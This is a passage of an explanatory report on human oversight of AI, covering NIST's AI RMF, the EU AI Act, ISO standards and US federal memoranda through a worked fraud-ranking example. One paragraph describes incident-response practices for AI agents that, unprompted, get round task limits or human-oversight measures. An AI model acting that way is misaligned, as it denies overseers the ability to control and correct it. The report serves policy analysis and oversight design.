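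Most of the suggested actions involve talking to people. NIST recommends regular interviews with end users about how they will share work with the system, standing channels for feedback, and research into the values and circumstances of those the system will affect. It wants affected groups to help set the priorities and definitions in an impact assessment, which involves them earlier and more deeply than asking them to comment on a finished product. It lists product requirement documents, user stories, user-experience research, systems engineering and ethnography as techniques, but doesn't explain how to choose among them. The remaining actions are to build trustworthiness into the requirements from the start and to work out how requirements depend on context.

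MAP 1.6 leaves some doubt about who must be consulted, since "AI actors" are people with an active role in a system's life cycle. A caseworker clearly has such a role and a claimant who has never heard of the tool does not, although NIST's list of actors and their tasks also describes affected individuals and communities. An agency could satisfy the wording of MAP 1.6 by eliciting requirements only from its staff and the supplier, since only the Playbook's suggestions include claimants.

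The documentation questions for MAP 1.6 could produce the following record for the fraud-ranking tool. The wording of the questions is shortened.

| Question | The agency's entry |
|---|---|
| What is the system for, and what is it not for? | It orders claims for review. A high rank is never a reason to cut or stop a payment. |
| What can people outside the organisation find out about it? | A public page lists the data the tool uses and its known weaknesses. Each letter to a claimant lists the facts in doubt. |
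| How will staff deal with changes in accuracy? | Caseworkers also review 50 claims a month drawn at random from all districts, and an analyst compares the results with those for ranked claims. |
| Which metrics does the organisation use? | The factor by which the list beats a random sample, and the number of people investigated in each district who had done nothing wrong. |
| What justifies its assumptions and limits? | Past records show where caseworkers looked for fraud. Ranks from districts with few past checks are unreliable until the random sample has covered them. |

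The roster covers 320 files a month, so the 50 random claims in the third entry leave room for 270 from the list. With fraud in 2 of every 100 claims, the sample will turn up about one case a month, or about 12 a year. That is enough for a rough yearly check on the ranking but far too slow to catch a broken data feed, so the agency needs a different kind of alarm for that. An engineer, a manager and an analyst filling in this form together would probably notice that a larger sample means a shorter list, and helping them notice such conflicts may be the form's main use.

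However, none of the questions under MAP 1.6 covers whom the organisation consulted or what they said, so an agency could complete the record without consulting anyone. The closest question is under MAP 1.2, where NIST suggests recording which views stakeholders shared and how the organisation took them into account. The agency would benefit from adding that question to this record, with a line for each request it turned down.

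### GOVERN 3.2: telling users and overseers apart

NIST's reasons for GOVERN 3.2 rest on the fact that the person who uses an AI system to do her job isn't necessarily the person who oversees it. The phrase "human in the loop" hides this distinction. A caseworker, for example, can't see the error rate across districts and doesn't have time to compile it.

Most of the actions NIST suggests in *Govern* are to write policies. These policies should define the roles of people who use, interact with or monitor the system, set standards of proficiency and training for operating and oversight tasks, and cover known difficulties when people and AI work together. NIST also suggests tracking information about the risks and outcomes of each arrangement. One of these entries mistakenly describes human-AI configurations as arrangements in which an AI system is a member of a mainly human team. Under MAP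 3.4, the term covers everything from fully manual to fully autonomous work. The wider meaning is more useful because it includes tools such as a sorted list, which few caseworkers would consider a team member.

NIST suggests that the records cover five topics: what outsiders can learn about the system, the appropriate level of human involvement, how the accountable people will respond to changes in accuracy, who has which responsibilities and delegated authority, and how the organisation checks that staff have the skills, training, resources and knowledge of the field. The agency can set out the responsibilities and authority in a table.

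| Role | Relation to the tool | Responsibility | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Uses it | Reviews the file and the claimant's answer, then decides | Clears any claim without a second signature |
| Team manager | Controls the workload | Keeps the monthly total within the hours on the roster | Shortens the list |
| Analyst | Monitors it | Compares results across districts and checks data imports | Reports a fault directly to the duty manager |
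| Duty manager | Oversees it | Decides what to do about a reported fault within one working day | Switches the ranking off |
| Director | Answers for it | Sets how many wrong accusations are too many | Withdraws the tool |

The analyst reports and the duty manager decides, so neither can assume the other has dealt with a fault. The two overseers in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example might make that assumption. The level of human involvement needs separate entries for stopping a payment and choosing whom to investigate. For skill, the agency requires two years' experience with unranked claims. The 50 random claims also help caseworkers stay in practice by giving each of them about 12 unranked files a month.

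GOVERN 2.1 applies the same idea to the organisation. NIST gives the example of testers who are independent of the developers and report to risk managers or directly to executives, which makes it harder for a project team to ignore bad results. At the agency, an analyst whose manager had championed the tool would be in an awkward position. Under GOVERN 1.5, NIST suggests ways for affected people, such as the claimants, to contest a problematic outcome.

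### MAP 3.5: finding out whether the oversight works

NIST's reason for MAP 3.5 is that AI systems have moved from supporting human decisions towards making decisions with little human input. In high-stakes settings, NIST considers it vital to evaluate how well oversight procedures work before deployment. Green similarly demands that agencies test whether people can carry out the oversight expected of them. NIST also treats oversight as a shared responsibility that won't work without the organisation's support and some means of holding people to account.

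The first action is to identify which features of the system need oversight. The organisation then sets up oversight practices, prepares training on the system's limits, and involves the relevant people in tests under realistic conditions. The documentation should explain how the system works in terms that overseers can understand. NIST also suggests evaluating oversight for "validity and reliability", and again after any extensive change. It doesn't define these terms here, but in their usual scientific sense, validity would mean that reviewers catch the errors they are meant to catch, and reliability would mean that two reviewers given the same file reach the same decision.

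The agency can test both. Suppose it selects 40 closed files that the tool ranks highly and whose true outcome is known from later appeals. The claimant was innocent in 20 of them and had committed fraud in the other 20. All four caseworkers review all 40 files without knowing the outcomes, and they see the tool's rank as they would at work. This takes 240 hours, half the time they have for reviews in a month. They find fraud in 12 of the 80 reviews of innocent claimants and clear the claimant in 8 of the 80 reviews of fraudulent claims.

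The caseworkers were right in 140 of 160 reviews, or 87.5 per cent, and a busy manager might stop reading there. But half of the test files were fraudulent, against about 6 per cent of the claims on the real list. Of 270 ranked claims, about 254 would be innocent and 16 fraudulent. At the same error rates, the caseworkers would wrongly find fraud in about 38 cases a month and rightly in about 15. (Files that ended in an appeal are probably harder than most, so the real figures may be better than this.)

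The documentation questions for MAP 3.5 wouldn't reveal this. They cover roles and delegated authority, skills and training, and the AI system's testing and performance. None covers the performance of the people overseeing the system, even though NIST's own actions include measuring that performance. So the agency has to add the two error rates to its record without being prompted.

NIST gives the guidance such a test needs in MAP 2.2 and MAP 3.4. In MAP 2.2, it recommends trying out the arrangement of people and AI in nearly real conditions and documenting the results. In MAP 3.4, it notes that domain experts seldom help design the systems they use and often don't need to understand machine learning. It sees the challenge as using what a doctor knows about medicine, which is also how the team at Duke treated physicians. On this view, a caseworker needs less training on algorithms than her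 employer may think, and more opportunity to use what she knows about claims. NIST also suggests defining certification procedures for operators, but it offers no curriculum or pass mark.

### Switching the system off

An agency needs a way to stop using a tool that fails the agency's own test or later proves faulty. Under MANAGE 2.4, an organisation has mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and the people responsible for doing so know their role. Recognising an inconsistency depends on how the organisation described the intended use earlier. A record that says only that the tool "supports fraud prevention" is too vague for anyone to tell when the tool has departed from it. If the agency recorded that a rank is never a reason to stop a payment, a caseworker who finds a payment stopped for that reason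 has grounds to report it.

When the agency switches the ranking off, someone has to decide which claims the caseworkers will review the next morning and what happens to the people who have already received an invitation. NIST warns under GOVERN 1.7 that carelessly deleting a permanently retired system can increase risk, because other systems may depend on it and investigators may later need its records. A claimant appealing against last year's decision would need the score and the data behind it, so the agency has to keep both.

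The person at the wheel of Uber's test cars could in effect switch the system off, but the difficulty was noticing in time that this was needed. MANAGE 2.4 doesn't cover how people notice the need to step in, so the organisation has to provide for that in its monitoring.

### Appendix C and the Generative AI Profile

In the Playbook's entry on MAP 3.4, NIST acknowledges, "Questions remain about how to configure humans and automation." Appendix C of the framework, on human-AI interaction, lists issues that need more research. People's roles in decision-making and oversight need clear definitions. The choices that go into designing and using a system reflect human and institutional biases. People and AI together can perform better than either alone, but they can also make more biased decisions. People also interpret the same output or explanation differently. Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis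 of 106 experiments has since measured how much the results of combining people and AI vary.

The first large addition to the framework was the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), which NIST released on 26 July 2024 for systems that produce text, images and other content. It describes 12 risks that such systems create or worsen, including "Human-AI Configuration". The name is confusing because the framework elsewhere uses "configuration" for any arrangement of people and AI, but here it means arrangements that go wrong. People may treat the system as if it were human, reject its output without considering it, follow its output despite other evidence, rely on the system too much or become emotionally attached to it.

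The profile gives five actions under GOVERN 3.2:

- arrange independent evaluations of the system, in proportion to its risks
- consider adjusting roles across the life of large or complex systems, for example in testing, content moderation and incident response
- define acceptable uses, including the kinds of request the system should refuse
- give users a way to send feedback, with proper instructions and some form of recourse
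- think through possible threats in advance.

The action on acceptable use would help the agency if caseworkers began asking its general-purpose assistant whether claimants sounded credible. The agency could ask the supplier to make the assistant refuse such requests, or forbid them in its own rules and check the logs. Independent evaluation fits less well, since an outsider testing the assistant in a laboratory wouldn't see what caseworkers type into it. None of the five actions describes what a person overseeing the assistant should do day to day.

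### Outcomes without thresholds

The main criticism of the framework is that its subcategories name outcomes but let the organisation decide how well it must achieve them. In the test of the four caseworkers, the agency defined, assessed and documented its oversight, so it could truthfully claim to have met MAP 3.5 whether the caseworkers wrongly accused 38 people a month or 3. An organisation that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about safety can set its standard after seeing the results.

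NIST describes the framework as voluntary, "non-sector specific" and "use-case agnostic", and presents this as flexibility for organisations of every size. A single limit on errors couldn't suit a benefits office, a hospital and a music service. But under MAP 1.5, NIST does suggest that an organisation set a maximum level of risk above which it won't deploy the system. It adds that the decision to deploy should be independent of anyone's financial or reputational interest.

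If the agency follows this advice, the criticism is much weaker. Suppose the director decides before the test to allow at most 10 wrong accusations a month. About 254 people on the list are innocent, so caseworkers may wrongly find fraud in no more than about 4 per cent of them. The test showed 15 per cent, so the tool stays off. But another director could set the limit at 50 and comply equally well. NIST can't reasonably choose between these limits, because the choice is political and depends on the law. Someone other than the agency should have a say in it, though, and a voluntary framework can't ensure that.

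The same defence works less well against the complaint that operators get little guidance. The right limit on wrong accusations depends on the sector, but people tend to follow outputs that sound confident in any sector. The Playbook's reading list for MAP 2.2 includes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it, but the actions in that entry don't include this step. NIST could have recommended it in any sector where a person reviews an output, with a note on how much time it takes. It could also have recommended recording how often reviewers overturn correct outputs.

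This may be partly because evidence was limited when NIST wrote the Playbook, and it is still uneven. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*, a March 2026 NIST report on monitoring deployed AI lists human factors as one of six things to monitor, and too little research on feedback between people and AI as one of the obstacles. Evidence on the framework's own effects is even harder to find. NIST collects examples of organisations that use the framework. These can show that a company adopted the subcategories, but not that its reviewers catch more errors as a result. A study of that effect would compare error rates before and after adoption, or between similar organisations with and without the framework.

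Profiles were meant to supply the detail that the general text leaves out. The one on generative AI covers a technology used in every sector, so it has the same difficulty with thresholds. A planned profile on critical infrastructure is the most relevant to a particular kind of workplace. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* announces a concept note for it, dated 7 April 2026. The profile is meant to guide "operators" towards specific practices. These operators are companies that run services such as power grids and water supplies, and they employ the engineers who watch the screens. It is not yet known whether the profile will describe those engineers' jobs in any detail.

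### The revision and the rules on who takes part

In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). The instruction on diversity also affects oversight because of how NIST arranged the subcategories.

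GOVERN 3.2, on oversight roles, belongs to a category whose heading commits organisations to prioritising "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", but its own text mentions none of these. NIST could move it under a new heading without changing anything for the agency except perhaps a number. MAP 1.2 is more exposed because its text says the people who establish a system's context should reflect demographic diversity, and the Playbook recommends teams with varied "lived experiences". If NIST deleted only the demographic wording, MAP 1.2 would still call for varied expertise and a record of who took part. If NIST deleted the whole subcategory, the question about what stakeholders said and how the organisation used it would probably go too, and MAP 1.6 has no question to replace it.

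Other documents suggest that careful rewording is more likely than wholesale deletion. The first two drafts of NIST's digital identity guidelines used the word "equity" more than 30 times, but the final version, released in August 2025, dropped it. Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025) reports that the contents page appeared to refer to "customer experience" instead. The Department of Homeland Security's updated policy on its own use of AI, in force since September 2026, removed or edited language on equity and underserved communities but kept most of the earlier version's scope and content, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. These cases don't establish what will happen to the AI RMF. "Customer experience" would also fit a fraud tool poorly, since the claimants the tool affects most are the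 ones the agency suspects.

The action plan placed the instruction under the aim of protecting free speech and American values, and people who share that aim may see the demographic wording as politics in a technical document. They can drop the wording and still have good reason to consult claimants, who know things about the agency's letters that no caseworker does. But a cautious official who is unsure which words are still acceptable may cut the consultation too.

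### New names and new documents in late 2026

ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order directs US agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and documents that no statute requires. The new term doesn't imply that a system is more capable, and a program that sorts benefit claims would presumably count as super intelligence under the order too.

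Federal documents use both "AI" and "SI" for now. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's long-standing AI topic page, now retitled, still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name at the end of September 2026. The Homeland Security policy also keeps "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. But a draft on attacks against machine-learning systems that NIST (2026) released on 9 November uses "SI systems" throughout. Anyone searching for federal guidance now has to try both terms.

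The most prominent document under the new name, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), concerns a different kind of oversight. NIST wrote it with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, building on its own cybersecurity work. It sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents in which an AI agent, without instruction, gets round the limits on its task or the measures meant to keep it under human oversight. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they may also apply to deployers. They are not intended for an agency with a ranking tool.

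Responsibility is unsettled in incident management too. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, reports on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. It lists clarifying who is responsible for what across developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

In August 2026, NIST's pages still described a revised version of the AI RMF as "in progress", with an update of the Playbook to follow. Several websites have nevertheless announced a version 2.0. *NIST AI RMF 2.0 update*, a page by the software vendor CallSphere, dates a draft to 8 April 2026 and says it includes a special profile for AI agents. NIST's own news from that week is the concept note on critical infrastructure, released on 7 April. An agency that wants to put MAP 1.6 or GOVERN 3.2 into a contract should cite version 1.0 and copy out the text it relies on, because the revision may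 change the wording or numbering.

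## From 2021: What law and international standards require of human oversight

In April 2021, as NIST was starting work on its voluntary framework, the European Commission proposed a binding law on AI. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties apply later. The strictest apply to *high-risk* systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The rest serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing, or deciding who receives or loses public benefits.

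The benefits agency's fraud-ranking tool would almost certainly count as high-risk. Its supplier could not rely on the exemption available to some listed systems that only prepare a human decision, because that exemption never covers systems that profile people, and scoring claimants for suspected fraud is profiling.

### What the developer has to build in

The European Commission's *Article 14* is an online edition of the Act's oversight provision that includes amendments up to July 2026. It requires developers, whom the Act calls "providers", to design high-risk systems and their interfaces so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build them into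 the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations properly, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

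The developer must make these things possible "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 puts no duty on the overseer, and it cannot ensure that she has time to do any of them.

Even the stop button takes some thought. Suppose the agency's tool stops payments unless a caseworker cancels the stoppage. If the duty manager halts the tool on the last day of the month because of a faulty data import, the system is in a safe state only if the pending stoppages don't go through.

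The duty to make output interpretable also limits how an agency can organise oversight. DWP, which is outside the EU, hides its model's score from the staff who review claims. An EU agency that did this could not name those staff as its overseers, because they could not interpret a score they never see. It would have to assign oversight to someone with access to the scores, such as the analyst.

### Two people to confirm a match

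Article 14 is much more concrete about remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a railway station with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each confirms 30 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 9 per cent. But both may wrongly confirm a grainy picture of a man who resembles the suspect, and in the worst case the second check removes no errors. Separate verification stops the second reviewer from deferring to the first, though both still know that the system has proposed a match.

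The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception, because authorities in these fields have an obvious use for such systems.

### What the deployer has to arrange

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article doesn't define support, but an agency would find it hard to argue that it had provided any if it expected caseworkers to complete eight files a day when each takes 90 minutes, a total of 12 hours of work.

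Deployers also have to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An agency whose appeals take a year should keep the logs longer, since the period has to suit the system's purpose. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it has to suspend use and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities.

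The agency must tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Under this rule, Rotterdam's benefit recipients, who could not find out whether the algorithm had flagged them, would at least have learned that the city used it in decisions about them. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in decisions that significantly affect them. Deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, although each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined.

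Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, also have to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment covers who is likely to be affected, the risks to them, how the deployer implements oversight, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results.

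The agency can do all of this without talking to any claimants. The European Commission's *Recital 96* says that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but a recital helps to interpret a law and does not create a duty.

### How the text and the dates changed

The Commission's 2021 draft already contained the five abilities, but it required overseers to "fully understand" the system, which is unrealistic for anyone supervising a large neural network. The final law requires a proper understanding of what is relevant. Legislators also tied the measures to risk, autonomy and context, and added the safe state. For biometric matches, they required the two checks to be separate and done by competent people, but added the exception for police and border authorities.

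The bigger change was to the duties of deployers, which the draft called "users". The draft required them to follow the instructions and left them free to organise the oversight that the developer had specified. The final law added the duty to assign competent, trained and authorised people, and the fundamental rights assessment. Without these additions, it would have regulated the stop button but included few requirements concerning the person expected to press it.

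These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before the first date and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products. Legislators' main reasons were delays with the standards and the national authorities.

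The Omnibus kept the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but changed several rules around them. A high-risk system already on the market before the new date is exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same model. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must nevertheless comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits agency that already has a ranking tool therefore has almost four years to comply.

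For high-risk products, the Commission may now limit individual requirements, including the one on oversight, where other EU product law protects people at least as well. It has until August 2027 to specify these cases. Machinery no longer falls under the Act's main regime, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules.

The Omnibus also softened a general duty to make staff competent with AI. Organisations must now support the development of "AI literacy" but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The duty to assign trained overseers is unchanged, so a deployer has to do more for its named overseers than for other users of the tool. An agency short of money might therefore name very few overseers. The Commission's planned guidelines now have to cover Article 26 as well, and they could address this incentive.

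Meanwhile, Article 22 of the EU's older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. It generally gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations planning oversight can take cues from the GDPR. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid by deciding, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving it draws strongly on it. Having a caseworker sign whatever the list suggests may therefore not exempt her agency from the rule.

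### What the standards add

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Following them is voluntary, but the law presumes that a developer who follows a *harmonised* standard meets the requirements that standard covers. A standard is harmonised when the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write international standards for AI, while the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing those for the Act.

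ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), usually cited as ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, resources and reviews an organisation uses to control its work with AI. The standard is in force and applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, and outside bodies can certify that they meet it. Certification covers an organisation's processes, so a certified agency's reviewers may still miss most of a tool's errors.

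A NIST comparison matches the AI RMF's subcategories with clauses in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For MAP 3.5, on defining and assessing oversight, it lists the clauses on responsible design and development processes, technical documentation, and information for users. It doesn't list the clause on verification and validation, where one would look for a test of whether something works.

ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), has also been in force since May 2025. It covers how and when to assess an AI system's effects, how to document the assessment, and how to fit it into an organisation's risk management. Its guidance is for both developers and users of AI. An agency could use it to prepare its fundamental rights assessment, but would still have to check the result against Article 27.

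ISO/IEC 42105 is also guidance, and it deals with human oversight itself. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) became a draft international standard in November 2025, and the German consultation on it closed on 16 February 2026. National standards bodies must approve such a draft before ISO and IEC can publish it as a standard.

The European draft, prEN 18229-3, matters more for Article 14. The German standards body DIN's listing, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), dates the draft to August 2026, with consultation in Germany until 7 October. The British standards body BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector. The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so the managers who draw up caseworkers' rosters are not its main readers.

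In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up AI standards by letting them skip the final vote, as a temporary exception, if the consultation produces a positive result. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation are then deferred to the next version. If the oversight draft takes this route, a union that spots a flaw in it may see the flaw corrected only after publication.

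EN 18286, a standard on quality management for developers, is further along. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) gives the standard's adoption date as 12 July 2026. However, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from June, lists it as "Not Harmonized", and adoption alone doesn't change that. Developers who want help with Article 14 sooner can turn to national regulators such as Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, which has written a guideline on it.

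### The US rules for federal agencies

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, but the White House sets rules for federal agencies. In April 2025 its Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum's strictest rules apply to *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety.

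Before using such a system, an agency has to test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, and the costs. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system has to review it, and an official has to accept the remaining risk in writing.

The memorandum also requires agencies to train and assess operators so that they can interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. Oversight must suit the use and include a fail-safe where practicable. People affected by a decision should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies must also monitor the system after launch.

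Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, for example if it would seriously impede critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB.

M-25-21 replaced a March 2024 memorandum that required agencies to consult affected communities and, where practicable, let people opt out of AI in favour of a human. M-25-21 calls for feedback from end users and the public where appropriate, and drops the opt-out. OMB memoranda bind agencies, but OMB can rewrite them without Congress. In December 2025 it added M-26-04, which covers the truthfulness and ideological neutrality of the language models that agencies buy, rather than oversight roles. States administer unemployment insurance, food assistance and Medicaid, so neither memorandum applies directly to most of the offices that process American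 benefit claims.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Binding or voluntary | Who carries the duty | Must affected people be consulted? | Must oversight be shown to work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 27 | Binding, from December 2027 for Annex III systems | The developer designs for oversight, and the deployer assigns people and assesses the impact | No, a recital only suggests it | People must be able to oversee the system "effectively", but the Act sets no measure or threshold |
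| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | The organisation seeking the certificate | No, though it must work out what interested parties need | It must evaluate its management system, not its reviewers' error rates |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Voluntary guidance | Nobody, though it addresses developers and users of AI | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42105 (draft) | Voluntary guidance | Nobody | No | No |
| prEN 18229-3 (draft) | Voluntary, with a legal advantage if harmonised | Mainly developers who choose to follow it | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
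| OMB M-25-21 | Binding on federal agencies, with waivers | The agency | Where appropriate, through feedback from end users and the public | Partly: the agency tests the AI and assesses its operators, but needn't measure how many errors they catch |

### Whether anyone can test compliance with Article 14

Critics of Article 14 focus on automation bias. The developer has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, but experiments with trained reviewers found that people who know about the bias still show it. A developer could put a warning in the manual and claim compliance while overseers kept approving wrong outputs.

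The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued in 2025 that such a duty is hard to enforce. They also thought the Act's focus on developers neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias, and questioned whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of awareness of it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues more broadly that it remains difficult to define when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise their own bias, or when they understand a system's limits well enough.

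Defenders can reply that EU product law is meant to state the aim and leave the measurements to standards. As with NIST's framework, no single error limit would suit every sector. Article 9 already requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand, and their technical documentation must assess the oversight measures needed. A standard could build on these requirements by having developers test typical reviewers on outputs with known errors and report how often the reviewers erred in each direction.

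The standard's drafters would first have to decide what counts as effective. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to do this. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, a person spots inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. In *synergy*, people correct the system when it is wrong and trust it when it is right, well enough that the two together outperform either alone. On average, combinations of people and AI did not achieve synergy in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Requiring synergy would rule out many arrangements, but if the standard required only handover, a caseworker who never notices a wrong accusation could still meet it.

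The Act leaves room for a test, as its defenders say. But the oversight standard is still a draft, and conformity assessment, in which a developer shows before sale that its system meets the requirements, is weaker than it sounds. Developers of most Annex III systems do the assessment themselves. The Omnibus lists the systems that outside assessors can be approved to examine, and the only Annex III systems on the list are biometric. Developers also test with reviewers they have recruited, who don't have the agency's deadlines or targets, and no conformity assessment covers how the deployer organises its staff.

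The Act's existing wording allows a solution to this. Article 14 lets the developer specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the developer's instructions. The developer of the fraud tool could supply 40 closed files with known outcomes and instruct every agency to test its caseworkers on them before first using the tool. Few developers would do this voluntarily, because buyers would find it easier to choose a rival that doesn't require the test. If the European standard required these instructions and became harmonised, most developers would probably include them, since following the standard would be the simplest way to be presumed compliant.

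## From 2024: Deriving oversight roles and testable requirements

The AI Act requires oversight to be effective but doesn't define effectiveness. As the Act neared adoption, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, proposed a definition that draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. They treated reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and worked out what a person needs to reduce it reliably.

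### Four conditions for an effective overseer

According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer with a broken stop button doesn't have it, and neither does a caseworker who clears a claim if her entry has no effect on the payment system.

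*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to act well, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would prevent it. The overseer can be unsure about some of this, but a caseworker who sees a high fraud score without seeing the deposit that raised it doesn't know what to check.

*Self-control* is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. A person can lose it through lack of sleep or because of the job itself. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles who has so little to do that any normal person's mind would wander.

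*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist overseer of a university admissions system, for example, could override high rankings for people of colour. Conflicting duties are a more ordinary reason for lacking fitting intentions. A hiring manager who has to invite only the strongest applicants has a reason to leave an unfair ranking alone.

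One failure can fall under more than one condition. The safety operator in Tempe, whose phone was streaming a television show, may have lost self-control in a tedious job, or her intentions may not have fitted the job. The remedies differ, since shorter shifts help an operator who can't concentrate, while one who has stopped trying needs closer supervision. Sterz and colleagues see the same ambiguity in automation complacency.

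Sterz and colleagues base moral responsibility on causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On this account, an organisation can't fairly hold a reviewer responsible for an error unless it has given her the power and knowledge to prevent it. People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

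Whether the four conditions are jointly enough depends on how one reads them. Power and knowledge have to be "sufficient" for the context, so whenever an overseer misses an error, one can conclude that she lacked one or the other. Sterz and colleagues kept the definition vague on purpose, because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of power and knowledge, and they did not specify how much is enough. This makes the definition more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

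The conditions also describe one person in one situation. A caseworker may meet all four for any file she opens, but if she has 500 files and time for 320, nobody oversees the other 180. Two overseers may each meet all four and still leave a fault uncorrected because each expects the other to deal with it, unless sufficient knowledge includes knowing what a colleague will do.

The four conditions are therefore most useful for finding out what a particular role lacks. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder these conditions. Training can help with all four. Accountability can help or hinder, because having to justify decisions may sharpen a person's attention but also discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues add that some of these links still need considerable empirical research.

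### Matching a system to the people around it

Checking a role against the four conditions requires a role to check. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, start with how the system behaves and compare that with what each person around it can do. Their method is for software with generative AI built in. It treats responsibility gaps as mismatches between the system and a role, and has four steps:

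1. **Describe the system pattern.** The analyst records the *control frequency*, meaning how often people can intervene, and the *transparency*, meaning how much of the system's reasoning and uncertainty they can see. She adds any other factor that affects oversight, such as the sensitivity of the data.
2. **Describe each human role.** She records the person's *authority* (operational, supervisory or audit) and *interaction mode* (active control, approval, monitoring or correction). Here too she can add factors, such as expertise or workload.
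3. **Look for gaps.** She pairs the system pattern with each role and checks whether the person can really answer for what the system does.
4. **Derive requirements.** She turns each gap into requirements, using an established method of requirements engineering.

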